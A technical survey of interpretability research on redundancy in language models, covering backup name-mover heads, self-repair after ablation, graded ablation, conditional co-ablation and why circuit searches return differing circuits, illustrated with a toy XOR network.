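In the XOR network with a duplicate neuron, let h2 and its copy h3 each have an output weight of −1. On the input (1, 1), ablating either neuron changes the output from 0 to 1, and ablating both changes it to 2. The two neurons' contributions add together, so duplication alone doesn't protect the output from ablation, however the neurons divide the output weight.

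Protection requires something that responds to the loss or ignores the surplus. For example, each copy can have the full output weight of −2, with a ReLU on the output:

output = relu(h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3)

On (1, 1), the value inside the ReLU is 2 with neither copy, 0 with one and −2 with both, so the output is 0 if at least one copy is present. Either copy alone is now sufficient on the four binary inputs, although the network computes a different function on other inputs.

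A backup needs to read the component it replaces. Let a neuron in a second hidden layer compute

k = relu(x + y − 1 − h2)

output = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·k

While h2 is intact, it is at least as large as x + y − 1, so k is zero for every input and does not change the network's function. If a researcher sets h2 to zero, k becomes relu(x + y − 1), which is what h2 computed.

None of these networks contains standing opposition between h1 and h2, even though h2 cancels h1's contribution on (1, 1). In the original network, h2 receives the inputs, not h1's output, so ablating h1 leaves the −2 in place.

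### Backup heads and self-repair, 2022 to 2024

The best-known example of a backup comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model finishes sentences that mention two people. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference (the gap between the scores of the two names before the softmax) fell by only 5%.

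They then looked for other heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers. The rest behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names, so in the biologists' terms the group is degenerate and not just redundant. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

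They also used joint ablation to check whether their circuit had left out redundant parts. If two subcircuits each suffice, a circuit containing only one performs as well as the whole model. Ablating that subcircuit in both exposes the omission, because the circuit fails while the model still works. Ablating random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. But when they built sets by choosing one head at a time to widen the gap, it reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was still incomplete.

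In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect alone would account for, even though its disruption of later layers might be expected to add to the damage.

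McGrath and colleagues tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the leading answer's lost logit. Part of this repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Another part came from MLP layers that normally reduce the leading answer's logit and now reduced it less. Deeper in the network, the MLP response accounted for almost all of the repair. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

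*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) moved from selected prompts to ordinary training text and from layers to individual heads. It defines self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

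Part of the repair came from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, and the smaller divisor gives the other components a larger effect on the logits even if their outputs stay the same. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the divisor falls by enough to multiply everything else by 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this mechanism offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

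Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier head's output and cancel less of it after an ablation. A few neurons usually did much of this, but which neurons did so varied by prompt. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had traced 39% of self-repair in one setting to attention heads that suppress words the model is about to copy. One such head, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), is among the heads that Wang and colleagues called negative name movers. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

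### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

A completely inactive backup looks the same as a useless component while the network is intact. In the XOR network, the backup k and the neuron relu(−x − y − 1), each with an output weight of −2, are both zero on all four inputs, so ablating either has no effect. After h2 is removed, k is the only one of the two whose ablation changes the output.

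Conditional co-ablation turns this into a search method. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start with a set of primary components that the researcher already knows. They ablate each other component twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the primary set, and score it by how much its effect grows:

score = size of effect without the primary set − size of effect in the intact network

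The effect of an ablation is the change it makes to the logits. The size of the effect is the variance of these changes over the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. Each word is weighted by its probability in the intact model, so changes to likely words count most.

If A is the primary component and size is measured as the squared drop in output, B's scores for the four arrangements in the table are 0 for shared work, 1 for both each-sufficient components and backups, and −0.49 for standing opposition. In these simple cases, the method therefore separates functional redundancy from shared work and standing opposition, but it cannot distinguish a spare that is always active from one that takes over.

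Gong and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight documented backups as the heads to find. They scored rankings by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
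| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters, as the third row shows, because heads that were important all along still have large effects after the removal and hide the newly important ones. Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of the ranking includes heads that aren't backups. Average precision, a stricter measure of how high the backups rank, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient-based method.

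General damage to the model does not explain the result. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Rescaling did not create the signal either, since the AUC for the name movers rose to 0.983 when the team prevented the normalisation from adjusting.

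They then checked whether the backups produce the repair. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. This test alone would not rule out standing opposition, because freezing an opposing component has the same effect in the table of arrangements.

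Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The scores correlated positively with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 test cases covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also depends on the researcher choosing the right primary set.

### Ablating a component by degrees

Complete ablation cannot show whether a backup switches on only when a component fails or responds gradually to any change in it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this with graded interventions. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer.

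Suppose a core neuron has the value u on one statement and u′ on its partner. At dose λ, the researcher sets it to

(u + u′)/2 + λ·(u − u′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If u = 5 and u′ = 1, these doses set the neuron to 5, 3 and 1. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of −1.5, which is beyond a full swap. Ordinary ablations therefore apply doses too, but the size of the dose depends on the prompt.

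At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later component by replacing its activity with its activity on the partner statement, and recording how much the lead of the right verdict shrank. In that partner run, the core received the same dose. They found that contributions approximately follow a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is called a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. The components were neurons and other fixed directions in the weights that promote or suppress words related to truth. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

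One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a fitted slope of −0.727 and, for true statements, an intercept of −0.332. Its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the core's signal removed and 0.40 after a full swap. The neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model, but less so as the core's signal fades. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like self-repair is this weakening of opposition that was already there. A component that reacted only to failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell far enough, and then its contribution would rise.

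They repeated the test on the name movers of GPT-2 small, using two of the three as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit lie in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of the seven as backups. The steepest slope by far was −0.886, for the copy-suppression head 10.7. The five backups' slopes ranged from −0.018 to −0.127. Two other labelled backups did not respond measurably.

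The slopes reflect the models' weights as well as the intervention. In the four larger models, a component's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights were more aligned with the core's output weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, alignment cannot predict the slope's sign, and it correlated about as strongly with the component's effect in the intact model as with the slope's steepness.

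### What remains of the backup account

The linear law is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict responses at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. A quadratic curve had about one-sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter. These results support a smooth, nearly linear response. Beyond a full swap the responses level off, so the law does not cover every ordinary ablation. For example, replacing one of the two core name movers with its average put 40% of the sentence pairs outside the range where the law applies.

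The choice of components also limits the result. Ahmad and colleagues selected them for their connection to truth-related words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The GPT-2 test covered ten heads, and two of them no longer passed when the fit excluded the intact model.

More importantly for the backup account, a negative slope does not imply that a component opposes the answer in the intact network. Its contribution there is c + γ, which can be negative, zero or positive. In the XOR network, for example, with h2 as the core and (1, 1) and (0, 1) as the pair, neuron k's contribution rises linearly from 0 to 2 as the dose falls from 1 to −1. The slope is −1, so k is a counterweight by this definition, even though it contributes nothing in the intact network and replaces h2 perfectly.

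The graded experiment is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not show that backups are absent. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit a gradual handover. The eight backups already favoured the right name before the name movers were removed, with a combined direct contribution of 0.57, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. On this measure, the backups added support rather than withdrawing opposition.

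Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism restores. They ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Weaker copy suppression by the known suppression heads supplied 0.32 logits, only about a third of the repair. Changes in the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits, and normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 is a net total, so it may include unidentified components whose opposition weakened.

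The balance changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. The largest model had much weaker suppression to release, and its other components also responded less. A test of redundancy on GPT-2 small is therefore a poor guide to how a larger model will respond.

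### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Another approach is to test every combination of components in a small group, rather than look for particular backups. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 MLP neurons and intervened on all 4,096 subsets of each group. The main experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is Simba, and checked whether the model now ranked Simba above Scar.

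Replacing all 12 neurons reversed the preference for most questions, and replacing 12 random neurons never did. Often far fewer were enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest successful subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference:

| Model | Questions where the full group reversed the preference | Of these, questions with disjoint successful subsets |
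|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident, meaning that the right answer's logit was only slightly above the alternative's. When the gap between the two logits was less than 4, disjoint subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of 13 when the gap was larger. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

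Neurons that each contribute part of an effect can produce such a pattern if the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse the preference, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, reversal takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs. The measured effects were close to additive. For each model, a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained between 84% and 90% of the variation among subsets in the typical question.

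Disjoint sets that can each *change* an answer are therefore weaker evidence of functional redundancy than disjoint sets that can each *produce* it. To demonstrate redundancy, a researcher would have to show that the model still answers correctly after losing either set alone, but not after losing both. The subsets also come only from 12 neurons that Yavuz chose partly for their individual effects, so groups that work only in combination could be missing.

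An earlier experiment in the same study shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model relied on this constant signal, but the neurons showed no sign of encoding which city was the right answer.

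The control also limits what can be concluded from the result for two-step questions. Substituting values from an unrelated question reduced the right answer's lead by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model. Much of the effect of substituting the matching first-step values may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying the alternative.

### A procedure for testing functional redundancy

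Before ablating anything, the researcher should state the job, the inputs and the performance that counts as doing the job. A continuous measure such as the logit difference is better than accuracy, because ablating a component that does part of the job may leave the model's answer unchanged, which would make the component look redundant.

1. *Choose the replacement value.* Zero removes a component's average output along with its information, and later components may depend on that average. The average keeps it, and a value from another input tests whether the information is specific to the original input. The choice can decide whether a backup seems to work. In the XOR network, k compensates for h2 on all four inputs when h2 becomes 0. If h2 instead takes its average of 0.25, k compensates only on (1, 1). On (0, 1) the output is 0.5 instead of 1, because k cannot become negative to cancel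 the extra signal. Researchers should therefore report at least two replacement values. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation, so that rescaling does not pass for repair.

2. *Ablate the components separately and together.* For two components this takes four runs, including the intact one. If the components share the work, the joint effect is close to the sum of the single effects. If both single effects are small and the joint effect is large, the next step is to ablate one component while freezing the other. Losing the repair points to a backup, and keeping it points to components that are each sufficient. If removing one component improves the output, standing opposition is more likely. When the partners are unknown, conditional co-ablation can suggest candidates, and restoring parts of a fully corrupted run can find alternatives that single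 ablations hide.

3. *Ablate by degrees.* The researcher moves the component from its intact value to the replacement in several steps and records the other component's contribution at each. A flat section followed by a rise suggests a threshold, while a steady rise suggests a standing connection. At least five steps are advisable, since a line through two points fits perfectly and three barely reveal a curve. The steps should stay within values that the component takes on real inputs. A straight line does not settle whether the component opposes, supports or ignores the answer in the intact network, so the researcher must measure that separately.

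4. *Compare with matched random sets.* The control sets should contain the same number of components from the same layers and undergo the same intervention. For a claim about backups, they should also match the primary set in the damage they cause, as in the test by Gong and colleagues. One random draw, which is what Yavuz used for each question, gives no idea of how much the results vary by chance, so several are better. Random sets cannot detect a group that supplies the same signal on every input. That requires values from other questions of the same type, including some with a different right answer.

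## When a search returns several circuits for one task

Automated searches can return very different circuits for the same task in the same network, for three possible reasons. One is a property of the network itself, which may have several routes that can each do the task (functional redundancy). The other two come from the analysis. The search may choose arbitrarily between two edges that matter about equally, or the analysts may have used different standards, such as different ablations or scores.

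### How a search chooses edges

ACDC, a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the value passing along the edge with zero or with the value from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the task. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effects of all edges at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's values on the normal and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the task score, then keeps the edges with the largest results. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Other methods, including Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, give every edge an adjustable switch and use gradient descent to find a small set of edges that still performs the task.

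In the XOR network, the circuit a search returns can depend on the order of its tests. Take the version with two full-strength copies of the second neuron, output = relu(h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3). If the search tests h2 first, the four outputs stay correct without it, so the search deletes h2 and must then keep h3. If it tests h3 first, it deletes h3 and keeps h2. The choice is arbitrary here because the two neurons are redundant, but it can also be arbitrary when many edges each contribute a little and any large enough selection of them passes the threshold.

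Chen and colleagues found this sensitivity in GPT-2 small. They changed only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within a layer, which doesn't affect the model's computation. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. The replacement value also affected circuit size. At the same threshold, ACDC kept 2,195 edges on average when it replaced values with zero rather than with values from a corrupted prompt.

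### Two accurate circuits with little overlap

To look for alternatives deliberately, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to DiscoGP for reusing edges from a circuit R that it had already found:

loss = fidelity + λ_s·sparsity + λ_c·completeness + λ_o·overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the network, l_e is the adjustable setting of edge e's switch, and σ maps l_e to a number between 0 and 1. The λs weight the terms. Fidelity measures how well the circuit does the task, sparsity penalises extra edges, and completeness favours circuits whose removal destroys performance.

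Their main task was indirect object identification (IOI), the Mary-and-John task on which Wang and colleagues found backup heads. The search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit produced the right name on every test prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

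Across nine tasks, pairs found in this way overlapped by 4.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. Without the penalty, the circuits from two IOI searches that differed only in their random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. The IOI pair differed more in its connections than in its components. Of the components that appeared in at least one of the two circuits, 64% appeared in both, compared with about 54% expected by chance for circuits this dense.

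Circuits with low overlap can also share an important part. When Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search 20 times with the penalty, the circuits together used 7,382 edges and had only 11 in common, but those 11 edges alone reached more than 90% accuracy. The 20 circuits could therefore share a small mechanism and differ mainly in the edges around it.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to a circuit of three that is right on 86.7% of prompts. These edges lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Without them, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. But when the prompts were split by the order of the names, it found accurate small circuits for each half that used none of the three. Whether these edges look essential therefore depends on how the researcher defines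 the task.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on the standard of success, because more circuits can meet a looser one. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when circuits had to reproduce the model's full output distribution, but by 6.4% when they only had to predict the right answer.

### Whether the intact model uses both circuits

Chen and colleagues distinguish their alternative circuits from backup heads, saying the circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". Their tests do not establish this, because a search that can switch off any edge may create a circuit that works only because the rest of the network is switched off.

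The XOR network with the backup neuron k = relu(x + y − 1 − h2) is an example. One circuit consists of h1 and h2, and another of h1 and k, each with its connections from the inputs and to the output. With all other edges set to zero, both circuits produce the correct outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. Deleting either circuit from the network leaves outputs of 0, 0, 0 and −2, so both also pass the completeness test. They share three of nine edges. However, k is zero on every input in the intact network, which therefore does not use the second circuit.

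The results for GPT-2 also cast doubt on the claim, because the second IOI circuit does not maintain the model's accuracy when the first is removed. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may fail when other parts of the network are active.

The three-edge circuit gives a more specific reason for doubt. It has no edges into the query and key inputs of head 10.7, so the head's queries and keys are the same at every position and it attends equally to all the words so far. In the intact model, this copy-suppression head attends selectively. If it suppresses each occurrence of a word equally, it will lower John's score more than Mary's, because John appears twice in the prompt and Mary once. The circuit could therefore solve the task by counting names,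 which the head does not do in the intact model. This explanation follows from the wiring and what is known about the head, but it still needs a direct test.

Ablations show that the full model does not need this route. The three edges form a chain, so cutting any one breaks the route, but each single cut left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to between 31% and 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Since one cut already breaks the chain, this further drop must come from the edges' roles in other routes.

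As additional controls, Chen and colleagues report the least accurate circuit for each task, the overlap in components, searches that differ only in random seed, and a replication on Pythia-160M. These make it unlikely that the result is a fluke of one search or one model, but they do not show which edges the intact model uses.

To find out, a researcher could take the edges that belong to only one circuit and replace their values in the intact model with values from a corrupted prompt, while freezing all other edges at their intact values. In the XOR example, changing h2 while k stays frozen changes the output. Replacing k with its value on another input has no effect, because k is always zero.

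Another test is to use a circuit to predict new errors of the intact model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers in which most weights are zero. They also found circuits by learning which parts to switch off, but replaced those parts with their average values. One circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. This suggests that a long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and the intact model did make this mistake. Gao and colleagues still call replacing parts with their average values an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

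### What the existence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that circuits with little overlap can perform the same task. It has four main assumptions:

- Each edge adds its contribution to the residual stream, and there is no normalisation.
- The effects of the edges on the logits add up approximately linearly.
- The model's preferred answer leads every other answer by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by at most δ, which is less than γ/2.
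- Two sets of edges with little overlap make almost the same total contribution to the logits.

If every logit moves by less than γ/2, the same answer keeps the highest logit, so both circuits give the same answers as the full model. This follows easily, but the third assumption already requires the circuits to stay close to the full model, and the fourth requires that two suitable sets of edges exist.

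A counting argument is meant to support the fourth assumption. It divides the possible contributions to the logits into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two must fall into the same bin and so have nearly the same effect. A further count shows when two of them must also have little overlap.

The argument has two gaps. First, circuits in the same bin match each other but need not match the model, since two circuits that give the same wrong answers would also share a bin. Second, the proof can allow more bins than there are circuits. The theorem uses a simpler graph, in which GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable edges and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each number the proof records at least doubles the number of bins, so recording one number for each of 157 prompts allows at least 2¹⁵⁷ bins. Counting therefore does not guarantee that even two circuits match each other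 on a test set of ordinary size.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Circuits can also differ because the researcher searched with different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences indicate different mechanisms. Their task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. Each sequence contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model then had to produce the target. The rule stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common, or from a control sample that followed their natural frequencies.

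They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlaps were 38.5% and 36.6%. Frequency therefore affected which edges the search kept, but repeating the search within a band changed far more of them.

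Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether edges found in only one condition helped that condition more than the others. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those specific to one condition, and measured accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where the search had found the added edges, and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of these gains, which they call transfer efficiency, was 97%. In the smallest model it was 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. They call this pattern "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but the edges that distinguish them help almost equally on all conditions.

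Limiting the core to edges found in every search can remove edges that the task needs. In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all models except the smallest.

Interchange interventions gave evidence that did not depend on the extracted circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

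Some results suggest real differences between the circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the higher-frequency bands, while circuits from the higher-frequency bands reached only 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits. The condition-specific edges also helped their own condition by 2 to 3 points more than they helped the others. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but so did nearly all of the measured gains in the three largest models. When averages replaced the ablated values, the advantage in these models was 5 to 7 points but was not statistically significant. The ablation tests therefore do not rule out slight specialisation.

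A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three frequency bands matched for word length. But low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger in this task, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models.

### Checking that the tests can detect a difference

Finding that circuits are interchangeable means little if the same tests would miss a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table.

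Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLP layers had the opposite effect. This confirmed, before any circuit search, that the rules depended on different components. The usual procedure then found the difference in all six models. Circuits overlapped by 79% when they were for the same rule and by 21% when they were for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also worked on each other's test prompts, while the edges specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other (transfer efficiency −5.6%).

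The control shows that the procedure can detect a clean separation in a small model, but not that it would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a large one. The circuits also include or exclude an edge at all prompt positions at once, so they would miss cases where two conditions use the same edge at different positions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their results directly support two sources of variation: unstable searches and several small subgraphs that perform equally well. They do not claim to have shown that the model contains several independent routes, which would require ablating several circuits in the intact model.

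### Edge-level and source-level scoring

The scoring method can hide missing parts of a circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects one of an attention head's 50 outgoing edges, source-level scoring restores the other 49.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level scoring on the edges that all five conditions shared. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model the difference was 22 points. The 85-point difference applies to this incomplete core, not to the full circuits, but it shows how much source-level scoring can raise the accuracy of an inadequate circuit. Because source-level scoring adds edges that a circuit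 lacks, it can also make circuits with different edges look equally good.

### One task under 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysts' choices more widely. It applied EAP-family methods to IOI in GPT-2 small, combining different search objectives, ablations, corrupted prompts, scores, thresholds, prompt variants and random samples, all taken from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

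A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the part of the model where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and put the circuit in one of three size classes. If n_c circuits produce statement c, and there are N circuits in all, the share of pairs with different statements is

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

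This share was 73.2%. The most common statement, which 41.1% of the circuits produced, was that the behaviour is located in early layers and the circuit is widely distributed. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that the behaviour is located in late layers and the circuit is sparse.

Much of the disagreement came from the circuits' size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour lay. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the searches found some stable information.

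The average of 27.1% includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges, all of which gave the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also gave only one statement, so agreement at those sizes is weak evidence about the search. Fixing a single analytic choice did not eliminate disagreement either. The choice of score had the largest influence, but 59.4% of pairs that used the same score still disagreed.

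These percentages measure how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's standards. They do not measure how many mechanisms the model contains. To test whether the circuits at least did the same thing, Mahale compared which prompts they got right and wrong. Pairs agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

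A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015, and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

### Why the studies disagree about interchangeability

The two studies varied different things and used different measures of function.

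| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | The search objective, ablation, score and other analytic choices |
| Quality of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model | Average accuracy from 51% to 95%, depending on size |
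| Measure of function | Mainly accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts beyond chance |

Many of the circuits in Mahale's comparison barely perform the task. About a third have only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes are right about 51% of the time. Low agreement between such circuits is not evidence that the model has several mechanisms for IOI. But their poor performance cannot explain the low kappa among the accurate circuits.

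For the four larger models, the two sets of results may be closer than the conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared individual examples and found agreement of 78% to 93% in these models. The circuits had average accuracies between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore roughly what unrelated errors would produce, so kappa might be low in this study too.

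Two circuits could share a central mechanism and still make unrelated errors. The full models rarely make mistakes on these tasks, so most of a circuit's errors come from what the search left out. If each circuit lacks different supporting edges, the two could fail on different prompts. Conversely, two circuits that are always right give the same answers even if their mechanisms differ.

The comparison itself may also be flawed. In Mahale's study, the random seed determines which prompts are sampled, and Mahale does not state that all circuits were scored on the same prompts. If they were not, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits computed.

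An experiment to test whether the circuits are interchangeable should use one model and task, and vary both the inputs and the analytic choices. It should keep only circuits of similar size that retain, say, 95% of the model's accuracy, and score them all at edge level on the same new prompts with the same ablation. Repeating the search with identical settings would show how much circuits differ because of search noise alone. If circuits from different settings agree as much as these repeats do, including in the size of the logit difference on each prompt, that supports the view that they are interchangeable. If they agree less, the researcher should test in the intact model whether the edges specific to each circuit carry different information.

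### Circuits that depend on the wording

Changing the form of a sentence may alter a model's computation more than changing its words. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on IOI, subject-verb agreement and number comparison. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then compared the circuits of prompts written from the same template and from different templates.

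Circuits were mostly similar for prompts with the same template but often differed between templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. A search that averages over several templates can therefore return a different circuit when the mix of templates changes. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the three-edge IOI circuit seemed essential only when the data included both name orders.

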